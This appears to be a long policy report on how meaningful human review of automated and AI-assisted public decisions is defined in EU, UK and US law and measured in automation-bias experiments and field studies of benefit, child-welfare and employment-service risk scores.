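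The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, interprets most of the terms in Article 22 of the GDPR broadly. Its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), which advises the Dutch finance ministry on selecting tax and benefit files, treats almost any choice a system makes about an individual as a "decision" if its effects are large enough. A human has to step in after that choice and before the person feels its effects. The extra trouble of a light, routine check isn't normally a significant effect, but a higher chance of serious consequences can be.

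An agency may therefore, without a special law, use a risk score to choose which files an official reviews, provided that review is meaningful. The regulator thinks that automatically storing the flag, or sharing it for other purposes, before anyone has reviewed it will quickly count as a significant effect and need specific legislation. Otherwise, a family could clear up a query about one benefit and still be under suspicion at another office.

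The main court ruling on these scores is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) and usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and gives it to lenders. OQ was refused a loan after a poor score and wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The obvious defence was that SCHUFA only supplied the score and the lender made the decision.

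The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. A poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to the law firm TLT's summary, *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank's refusal had been the only decision, SCHUFA would not have had to give the applicant the information required for Article 22 decisions, even though SCHUFA was the one that knew how the score worked.

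A vendor's fraud score could therefore count as a benefits agency's decision even if an official signs every refusal. Suppose two offices buy the same score, and officials refuse 97 of every 100 high-scoring claims in the first office and 40 in the second. Under the Court's reasoning, the score is probably the decision in the first office and probably not in the second. The Court set no percentage. It relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, as the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) notes.

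A high rate of agreement doesn't prove deference, however. If 97 of the 100 claims were fraudulent, careful officials would refuse 97. Under the ICO's 2019 advice, as Data Protection Report describes it, a decision may count as automated when reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. This is a better test than a percentage. A supervisor could ask reviewers for their reasons in a sample of cases, or check whether anyone identified the three honest claimants.

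Hiding the fraud score from DWP employees changes the SCHUFA analysis because they can't draw strongly on a score they never see. They may still draw on the referral itself.

The penalties for omitting human review can be large. CNIL, the French regulator, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that its Dutch counterpart fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, with no human involvement. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber plans to appeal and maintains that its policies include human reviews. A deactivated driver loses income much as a claimant does when a benefit stops. But since the regulator found no human involvement, the case gives little guidance on how good a review must be.

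### The UK test since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, and these would still affect many disability benefit decisions.

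Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, partly because reviewers find a complex profile hard to explain or challenge. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March 2026, sets out five criteria for the human:

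- They review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome.
- They are able to influence the outcome.
- They have the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
- They have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks.
- They take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

These five requirements cover authority, evidence and competence quite well. They require the review to happen early enough, but they don't require the reviewer to spend enough time on it. An official with two minutes for each file could claim to meet all five, although the ICO also wants involvement to be active and "not just a token gesture", which ought to rule out such a brief review.

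The reviewer should apply the criteria to every decision about a person. If an organisation spot-checks 5 refusals in every 100, the other 95 are still automated. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of how the reviewer took part.

The ICO counts approving a benefit or permit as a significant decision, as well as refusing one. DWP's automatic approvals of benefit advances would therefore probably need the safeguards too, though few people will contest a payment they asked for. Parliament chose a narrower test for law enforcement bodies, covering only adverse effects. This test is in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a part of the Data Protection Act that took its present form in 2025.

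In one of the draft's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, which sets a low bar. A manager who looks only at the clocking-in data will not find out that the clock was wrong or that the employee had permission to start late. Michigan's unemployment agency could have had someone reread every wage mismatch in its fraud system and still accused thousands of innocent people. A better example would have had the manager ask the employee before issuing the warning.

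The guidance may have changed since. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026, promised final guidance for that summer, and does not expect its statutory code of practice to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so a settled text would help.

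### Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the US memorandum

Unlike Article 22, which applies to decisions, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The Act also requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

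Article 14 also requires vendors to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. This requirement is sensible and unusual in legislation, but a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still miss an error after 150 files. A stricter rule would have required agencies to test whether overseers catch wrong outputs.

These duties don't apply to benefits systems until December 2027, but they already influence how regulators read the GDPR. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) uses Article 14 to help explain the purpose of human intervention. The regulator's final guidance, from July 2025, requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A reviewer who only checks that the model received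 the right figures would not meet that requirement.

The US memorandum M-25-21 is looser. In Vought's wording, oversight must be "suitable" for the use, and people get "a timely human review" and a chance to appeal only "when appropriate". An agency may extend an appeals process it already has, and the process should not put unnecessary burdens on the person. The three texts compare as follows:

| Condition | UK draft guidance | EU AI Act, Article 14 | US memorandum |
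|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Able to disregard, override or reverse the output | "Suitable" oversight and intervention |
| Evidence | Considers the relevant data and factors | Able to interpret the output correctly | Not specified for reviewers |
| Competence | Understands the system's logic, limits and risks | Understands its limits and is aware of automation bias | Periodic training in interpreting the output |
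| Time | Review before the decision takes effect | Not specified | "Timely" review, when appropriate |

"Timely" loosely limits how long the claimant waits, but does not specify how long the reviewer should spend on the case. The clause also applies to people already "affected by AI-enabled decisions", so an agency could stop a benefit first and offer the review afterwards. The agency could also send these reviews to staff who see only the model's summary, and argue that it had complied.

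The looser wording has some merit because the memorandum covers everything from benefits to medical devices, and a single detailed test might suit none of them. Some agencies also have appeals procedures stronger than anything a short clause could require, and the constitutional rules in *Mathews v. Eldridge* still apply. But "when appropriate" gives the most freedom to agencies with weak procedures, where claimants most need the clause.

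### What Dutch officials knew about flagged files

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal tests the evidence condition. In the years up to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It often demanded back a whole year's benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, which drove many families into serious debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

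The authority used a model to score applications for the risk of error, and employees reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these employees received no information about why an application had a high score. The model's risk factors included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty is a campaigning organisation and its account concerns one model, so it doesn't establish what every official in the scandal knew.

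If the account is right, the employees could check the application but not the reason it had been flagged. An employee who knew that foreign nationality had raised the risk score could have discounted the score. Without that information, she had to look for something wrong in a file marked as risky, and childcare paperwork is complicated enough that she would often have found something.

Later advice from the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, would rule this out. The regulator says the official must know how the selection rule works and how it influences the final decision, and the agency must be able to account for this so that the person can contest the decision in court. The regulator did not investigate any facts for the advice, so the advice can serve as a standard for judging the scandal, but not as a finding about it.

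DWP's blinding seems to conflict with this standard, because its employees also don't know why a request reached them. But they receive control cases too, so a referral is weaker evidence that a request is high-risk. Telling employees that a file is high-risk without saying why is worse than telling them everything or nothing. An agency could train officials in how the rule works and show them the reason for a particular flag only after they have recorded a first view.

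Better information would not have prevented the whole scandal. Many parents came under suspicion because the authority was investigating their childcare agency, not because of a score. The authority also long interpreted the law as requiring full repayment even for small faults. An official who understood the flag perfectly could still have sent a ruinous bill, because she was not allowed to ask for less.

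### Whether detailed review tests can work at scale

The strictest tests take a lot of resources, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens itself calls automated decisions indispensable for public bodies. A detailed test can also make review worse. If officials have to tick five boxes on each of 210 files, the paperwork takes time they need to examine the evidence.

As with delay, the objection is much weaker if an agency concentrates its reviewers on adverse decisions. Suppose 190 of the official's 210 files are renewals that give people everything they asked for, and the software completes them without human review. The official then has 21 minutes for each of the other 20, which is just enough for the steps in the table, so the agency doesn't have to hire the other nine officials.

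The 190 renewals are then automated decisions, so the agency needs a legal basis for them. UK law now allows most automated decisions with safeguards. Dutch law allows public bodies to automate decisions that aren't based on profiling, and the Dutch regulator thinks this can cover a tax return that a risk model did not select for a manual check. The model influences who gets checked, but the tax calculation doesn't depend on the profile. The tax authority must still disclose in the assessment that it used risk selection.

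Concentrating review on uncertain cases is harder, because a model can be confident and wrong. If a database matches a wage record to someone else with the same name and date of birth, the match may look perfect. An agency that sent officials only the doubtful matches would end that person's benefit without a review. Agencies should therefore use uncertainty to add favourable cases to those that officials review, and never to remove adverse ones.

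Even adverse cases alone can exceed what staff have time to review. If a new data match flags 2,100 cases for termination overnight, one official reviewing 21 a day needs 100 working days. The agency can add reviewers, keep paying benefits until someone reviews each case, or raise the cut-off so that the match flags fewer cases. All three cost money, and managers will be tempted to have the official finish in ten days instead, at two minutes a case.

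## Automation bias in experiments with test cases

To measure how often reviewers follow a machine's wrong advice, researchers use test cases whose right answer they already know, or in which the machine's advice conflicts with other evidence.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, divides automation bias into commission errors (following a wrong output without checking it or despite contrary evidence) and omission errors (missing what the system did not flag). An agency can't find omission errors by counting overrides, because when the system misses something there is no output to override.

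### Five responses to one benefit file

Suppose an officer is reviewing Anna Bakker's housing benefit. An AI system recommends ending the benefit because a wage database lists her as a warehouse employee, but her file contains a letter from the warehouse confirming that she left after a week. A clerk has also typed her monthly rent as €85 instead of €850, which makes her payments too small, and the system has not flagged the error.

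| Response | What the officer does |
|---|---|
| Commission error | Ends the benefit as recommended, despite the letter |
| Omission error | Keeps the benefit going but misses the wrong rent, which she would have checked if she had worked without the system |
| Justified reliance | Finds no letter in the file, confirms that the wage record is Anna's, and accepts it because audits have found such records reliable |
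| Selective adherence | Believes the letter when the claimant is called Bakker, but follows the machine when an identical file has a Moroccan surname |
| Algorithm aversion | Has recent payslips proving that Anna still works there, but rejects the recommendation because it came from a computer |

Justified reliance can still produce a wrong result. If the warehouse never sent the letter, the officer may end the benefit of someone who has no job. This mistake is not automation bias, because nothing in the file contradicted a source that is usually right. Whether the officer should have phoned the warehouse first depends on how often such records are wrong and how much Anna would lose.

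To identify selective adherence, a researcher needs two files that differ only in the claimant's name, because an officer who accepts a single recommendation may simply have found it convincing. The researcher also has to offer the same advice from a human to tell whether people reject advice because a machine gave it.

### Why agreement does not show bias

The rate at which officers accept wrong machine output can overstate automation bias, because officers might have made some of the same mistakes without it. Suppose officers accept the output in 45 of 100 files where it is wrong. If similar officers who never saw the output would have made the same mistake in 30 of those files, the output accounts for only 15 of the errors. The other 30 come from difficult files or poor training, and switching off the AI would not prevent them.

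*From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an experiment on predicting income and reoffending that accounts for people making the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its advice. Some participants saw no AI recommendations. The researchers calculated how often these participants' answers matched the AI's wrong ones, and used this as a baseline for the groups that saw the AI's advice.

This calculation requires a right answer, and some decisions don't have one that people agree on. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of fairness in hiring, which EU courts judge more by context than by statistics. If lawyers can't agree on whether the unaided decision would have been fair, it is hard to prove that the AI improperly influenced the reviewer. The same problem would arise in deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. Past official decisions are a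 poor substitute because so many are wrong. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites an estimate that 44% of denials of SNAP food assistance are incorrect.

Researchers also have to choose a comparison group. They can compare reviewers who have the machine's advice with reviewers who have none, which shows whether the advice causes errors. They can also compare machine advice with identical human advice, which shows whether people defer to a machine because it is a machine. The first comparison matters more for Anna, because she loses her benefit even if the officer would have trusted a consultant just as much.

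### The flight simulator experiment

In the classic experiment on automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999, *Does automation bias decision-making?*) compared errors in a simulated flight task between students who had an automated aid and students who did not. According to Aviation Today (2000), 80 student volunteers took part, half of them with the aid. The NASA report gives detailed results for an experiment with the same design and number of students, which is very probably the same one.

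Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Together, the flights included 100 events that required a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid announced most events and recommended a response, but it missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

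Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, or 65%, although their instruments showed the instructions were wrong. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Elsewhere the report gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six would leave at most 59%.

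On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They knew it was imperfect and still failed to check it. In a second experiment, Skitka found that students followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and that adding a second crew member made no significant difference.

Even so, the aid improved the students' overall performance. Those who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. According to the 1999 abstract, participants without the aid did better, which seems to refer to the events where it failed. At these rates, the aid would no longer improve overall performance if it failed on about one event in five, assuming students kept relying on it as much.

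That trade-off is harder to accept in a benefits office than in a simulator, because the 11 extra correct decisions and the six extra mistakes would affect different people. A claimant who lost her rent money through one of those mistakes would not benefit from the improved average.

### Three Dutch studies of machine and human advice

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested whether people making a public decision follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In three online experiments, participants acted as board members of a Dutch high school and chose which of three teachers finishing a trial year would not have their contract renewed.

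For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. The researchers told about half of them that the score came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from consultants. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate.

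The table shows how many participants followed the score by letting go of the teacher who scored 4. An odds ratio above 1 would mean that participants followed the algorithm more than they followed the consultants.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the consultants | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) |
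| 2, March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) |
| 3, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |

None of the three studies found that participants followed the algorithm significantly more than identical human advice, and the civil servants followed it significantly less. The paper's abstract describes study 3 as "supporting our prior findings as to automation bias", which is easy to misread because the earlier studies had found no automation bias.

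The null result for citizens does not rule out a modest effect. In studies 1 and 2 combined, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the consultants, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.48. If the true effect were at the upper end of that interval, about 15% would follow the algorithm.

The civil servants took part weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and about a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore attribute the civil servants' distrust of the algorithm mainly to the scandal. This is plausible, but they had no comparable group from before the scandal.

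Studies 2 and 3 also tested selective adherence. The lowest-scoring teacher had either a typical Dutch surname or the Moroccan surname El Amrani. In study 2, among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the low score when the teacher had the Moroccan surname and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. The researchers count this as selective adherence, but the evidence is weak. The p-value is 0.042 on a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction, and 0.083 on a two-sided test, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

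Most of that gap also came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. They followed it 12.9% of the time for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2% for the Dutch one. Among those who thought it came from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The difference between these two gaps could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that algorithms reduce the problem. It also gives only weak support to the claim that people apply stereotypes when they follow an algorithm.

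Study 3 found the opposite pattern. The civil servants followed the low score for 5.0% of Moroccan-Dutch teachers and 8.3% of Dutch ones. The scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination, or they may have wanted to appear unprejudiced in a survey from a panel linked to the government.

The low percentages do not show that civil servants are good at catching a machine's errors. The task had no right answer, since the teachers were fictional. A participant who believed the score was 95% accurate had good reason to follow it, and by that reasoning the roughly nine in ten who ignored it were mistaken. The studies also did not test omission errors, because participants saw the conflicting evidence side by side and did not have to look for it.

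### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a small loan to repay, so some choices were measurably better than others. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

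Of the professionals, 460 worked alone and 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 used a generic AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and they didn't follow either much. Even when an AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and those with an AI earned no more than those without one. The researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants, so the AI's advantage might be smaller with new ones. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that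 the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

Yet the AI still changed which applicants they favoured. Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI turned it into a preference for men and also led to discrimination against Italians. People who rejected much of the AI's advice therefore still passed on its discrimination, so an agency has to check which outputs its officials override rather than take frequent overrides as proof that they are catching errors.

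The paper also concludes that participants followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. This need not be selective adherence, because their own preferences influenced their choices equally strongly with either AI or with none. A manager who prefers men will agree more often with an AI that prefers men, even if he trusts it no more than any other AI.

### Reviewing a language model's suggestions

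A language model can give a wrong answer with a fluent explanation, which may make the error harder to spot than a wrong score. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of chatbot advice on caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people with SNAP and other complex programmes. The researchers wrote 770 difficult but realistic multiple-choice questions, and experts verified the answers. A randomly chosen control group answered without help and got 49% right. The other caseworkers saw chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers varied.

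This is a good design for measuring automation bias because it has verified answers, an unaided group and suggestions the researchers know are wrong. The 49% shows why the unaided group matters, since caseworkers who accept a wrong suggestion might well have got the question wrong without it.

*Due Process on Hold* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial and says it found that chatbots help caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots are accurate. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that accuracy improved by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the most difficult cases. If that means 40% more correct answers than the control group's 49%, caseworkers with a chatbot still got about three in ten questions wrong. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, a report by Chen, Esposito and colleagues from the company that developed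 the chatbot and its university partners, adds that newer staff benefited most. Newer staff may also be the least able to recognise a wrong suggestion.

An average gain can hide the harm from wrong outputs, as the flight simulator showed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that harm separately. It compares raters who labelled items with various forms of AI assistance against raters who had none. When the model was wrong, three forms made raters significantly less accurate than no help at all:

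| What raters saw | Fall in the odds of a correct label when the model was wrong |
|---|---|
| The AI's judgement, evidence and reasoning | 54% |
| The same, plus its confidence | 47% |
| Its judgement and confidence only | 30% |

A 54% fall in the odds of being right would take a rater from 70% accuracy alone to about 52%. The falls were not statistically significant when raters saw only the AI's judgement, or evidence and reasoning without a judgement. But the largest of these falls was 29%, almost the same as the smallest significant one, so these forms of AI help are not necessarily safe.

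The largest falls came when raters saw both a judgement and the reasons for it. The figures compare each form of assistance with no assistance, not with the other forms, so they don't prove that explanations increase deference. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about giving officials an AI's reasoning to help them judge its recommendation. An official who reads a well-argued case for ending Anna's benefit may be less likely to give the warehouse's letter proper weight.

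### What test cases leave out

None of these experiments had benefits officials decide cases in their own programme. The Los Angeles caseworkers advise claimants but don't rule on claims, and the Dutch civil servants, who came from ministries, local government, the police and similar bodies, had to choose between teachers.

The workload was also much lighter than in many offices. The Dutch participants made one decision each and the Joint Research Centre's professionals made 12, while an official with a quota might have 210 files to finish in a day. Someone who weighs two pieces of evidence carefully in a ten-minute survey may not do so on the 150th file. Students in the flight simulator were busier and made many more errors by deferring to the automation, but their task differed in so many other ways that workload may not be the reason.

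Test cases usually contain far more machine errors than officials would see at work. The flight aid failed on 12 of 100 events, and the teachers' scores conflicted with the written evaluations every time. If a benefits model is wrong in one file out of 200, an official who reviews 21 files a day will see a wrong output about once every two weeks and could easily stop checking for errors.

Repeated use could therefore increase deference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that this could happen if officials get used to a system that performs well. Digital Government Hub reports, however, that use of the Los Angeles chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot. Caseworkers may have trusted it less, or they may have saved it for their hardest questions, where they were least able to check the answer.

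Legal responsibility could make officials either more careful or more deferential to the AI. An officer who must sign a refusal and defend it on appeal may read the file more closely than a survey participant would. She may also feel safer following the AI, because if she overrides it and is wrong, she alone will be blamed. In the follow-up interviews reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), professionals generally put their employer's perspective ahead of challenging its norms. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Because only 13 volunteers took part, this is weak evidence of how officials might behave under pressure from managers.

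Finally, the participants knew that nobody would lose a home because of their answers. The Joint Research Centre's professionals earned about €4 to €6 on average, depending on the task. Unlike a fixed test file, a real claimant can also phone, complain or bring another payslip, which gives the official a chance to notice a mistake. Live cases include all these pressures, but researchers studying them seldom know what the right decision would have been.

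## How officials use machine scores in real cases

An agency can easily count how often its officials override a machine's output, but the rate is hard to interpret. A low rate can mean that officials defer to a bad tool, or that the tool is seldom wrong. A high rate can mean that they catch its errors, or that they reject good advice. Suppose that four offices each receive 1,000 recommendations to end a benefit:

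| Office | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 (2%) | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 200 | 20 (2%) | 18 | 182 | 2 |
| C | 200 | 200 (20%) | 180 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 20 | 200 (20%) | 18 | 2 | 182 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but B wrongly ends 182 benefits and A wrongly ends two. Offices B and D each make 184 mistakes, although D's officials override ten times as often. Most of D's mistakes cost the agency money, while most of B's end benefits that households should have kept.

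Agencies know how many machine recommendations their officials overrode, but they rarely know how many of all the recommendations were wrong. Researchers have found a few ways around this problem. In Pennsylvania, a software fault produced wrong scores, and researchers could later calculate the correct ones. A Colorado county showed its officials scores for a randomly chosen group of families but not for others. In Sweden, a booking system matched jobseekers with caseworkers more or less by chance.

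### Scores known to be wrong

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker decides whether each report needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing workers a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that a child will be taken into care or reported again. If the score for being taken into care was 18 or more, the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

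*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a tool that sometimes showed workers the wrong score because some database queries wrongly returned zero for facts about a family. The study compared the scores on the screen with recalculated ones. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. If they had deferred to the tool, they would have followed wrong scores as often as right ones.

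They could probably do this because they had the caller's account and could look up the county's records themselves. If the model counted a parent's earlier cases as zero, a worker who opened the file could see them.

The study is good evidence against blind deference, but it doesn't show that workers catch most errors. The wrong scores were usually close to the right ones, so the study is weaker evidence of how workers handle large errors. It also counted a score as wrong only if it differed from the model's intended output, although a correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to a particular child.

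### A randomized trial in Colorado

Researchers can test a tool by giving only some officials access to it and comparing what happens to the people affected, without having to decide which recommendations were right. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a test of this kind involving 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022.

Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. They read out each allegation, looked up the family's history and had to agree on whether to send an investigator. They sent one for about 30% of reports. The trial randomly assigned each household to a group the first time it came up and kept it in that group if someone reported it again.

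For families in the treatment group, teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the household's highest score shown most prominently. The score predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. A display in the corner gave the probability, which was under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Teams got no explanation of why a score was high or low, and they were free to ignore the scores. They wrote the score down in at least 73% of cases.

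Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.034 fewer per child than the control group's average of 0.166. The p-value is 0.068, and the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 43% fall to a 2% rise. A real reduction is therefore likely, but the trial doesn't rule out no effect. In the January 2025 draft of the same paper, Grimon and Mills (2025) reported a 29% fall, which the later version supersedes.

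The other results are in the same direction. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not how to combine them. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, or by roughly 20 children. That drop is large, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison, so it deserves more caution.

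For 11% of the children in the treatment group, the score happened to be temporarily unavailable when workers tried to look it up. Those children did about as well as the control group, which suggests that the score made the difference, rather than the extra attention of being in a trial.

### How teams used the scores

An override rate would not have shown this improvement. Teams with the score investigated the same share of families as teams without it, and they didn't investigate high-scoring children any more often. An auditor who treated a high score as a recommendation to investigate would have concluded that the workers ignored the tool.

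Grimon and Mills found that teams that saw the score chose better among children with similar scores. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, the later harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen the score, though this result is only marginally significant. Among children they did visit, the share found with injuries rose from 6% to about 11%.

The researchers think the score summarised the family's past, which left workers more time to consider the new allegation, which the model didn't use. Teams with the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior". The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Word counts are a crude measure of attention, but the explanation fits the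 other results.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 recorded team meetings in Douglas County, another Colorado county. The meetings covered 207 reports, and only some teams, chosen at random, could see a score.

Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the tool relied too much on the past and on particular risk factors, or that it lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which workers changed a decision after seeing a high score. They also found no principled opposition to the tool, so general algorithm aversion does not describe the workers' behavior well.

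Ignoring a score near the middle of the scale can be sensible, because it gives a team little reason to change its mind. In Douglas County, a child scoring below 9 had less than a 5% chance of being placed outside the home within two years. Even at the top score of 20, the chance was 35%.

Dismissing a score because it conflicts with one's own view is more worrying, since a second opinion could be most useful when the two disagree. The workers' complaint about context was fair, because the model used administrative records. But they could make the same complaint in every case, including those where the family's history should have changed the decision.

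The two Colorado studies may have measured different effects, which could explain why one found better results for children and the other found almost no changed decisions. A transcript can show that a team changed its mind after seeing a score, but it is much less likely to show that a low score led someone to ask about a sibling and that the answer settled the case. The Douglas County recordings also date from soon after the tool was introduced, when workers had little experience with it.

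The trial also suggests that a score can correct a human bias. When officials did not see the score, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children in that range, but the rates were similar when officials did see it. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some comparison groups had as few as 23, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

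### Whether officials do better than the tool alone

The Colorado trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, partly because state law wouldn't allow it. The law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history, and forbids one when the allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, even if the family has a long history.

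Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They used children's actual outcomes where workers had made the same choice as this rule. Where the choices differed, they made assumptions that favoured the algorithm. For instance, they assumed that children whom workers investigated but the algorithm would have skipped would have been no worse off without an investigation.

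Even on these assumptions, workers with the score did better than automation at preventing harm across the realistic range of benefits from an investigation. The difference was not statistically significant, so the advantage of assisted workers is plausible but not proven. The designers had also deliberately kept the current allegation out of the model. A model that included it might do better on its own, but it might also leave workers with less to add.

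The workers might have beaten the algorithm because they knew the allegation and could consider whether another visit would help. The algorithm predicted a child's risk, not whether the child would benefit from an investigation. A child at great risk may still gain little from another investigation, and 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the year before the report.

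Caseworkers at Sweden's Public Employment Service also had a chance to improve on an algorithm's predictions, but on average they did worse than the algorithm. The algorithm estimates how likely a jobseeker is to find work and recommends either searching independently or joining a programme, such as coaching or training. Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the score, and usually make the final decision. Rambjer (2025) studied 130,705 of these decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022 in *Prediction versus Discretion*.

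Jobseekers book a time online without knowing which caseworker they will meet, and the service assigns the meetings in no systematic way. Each caseworker therefore sees a similar mix of people, so later differences in employment between caseworkers' groups should mostly reflect the caseworkers' decisions.

One of the service's aims is to save programme places for people who are unlikely to find work alone. If a caseworker selects well, many of the people she leaves to search independently will soon have jobs. Rambjer compared the employment rate among those people with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by selecting the same share of people to search independently.

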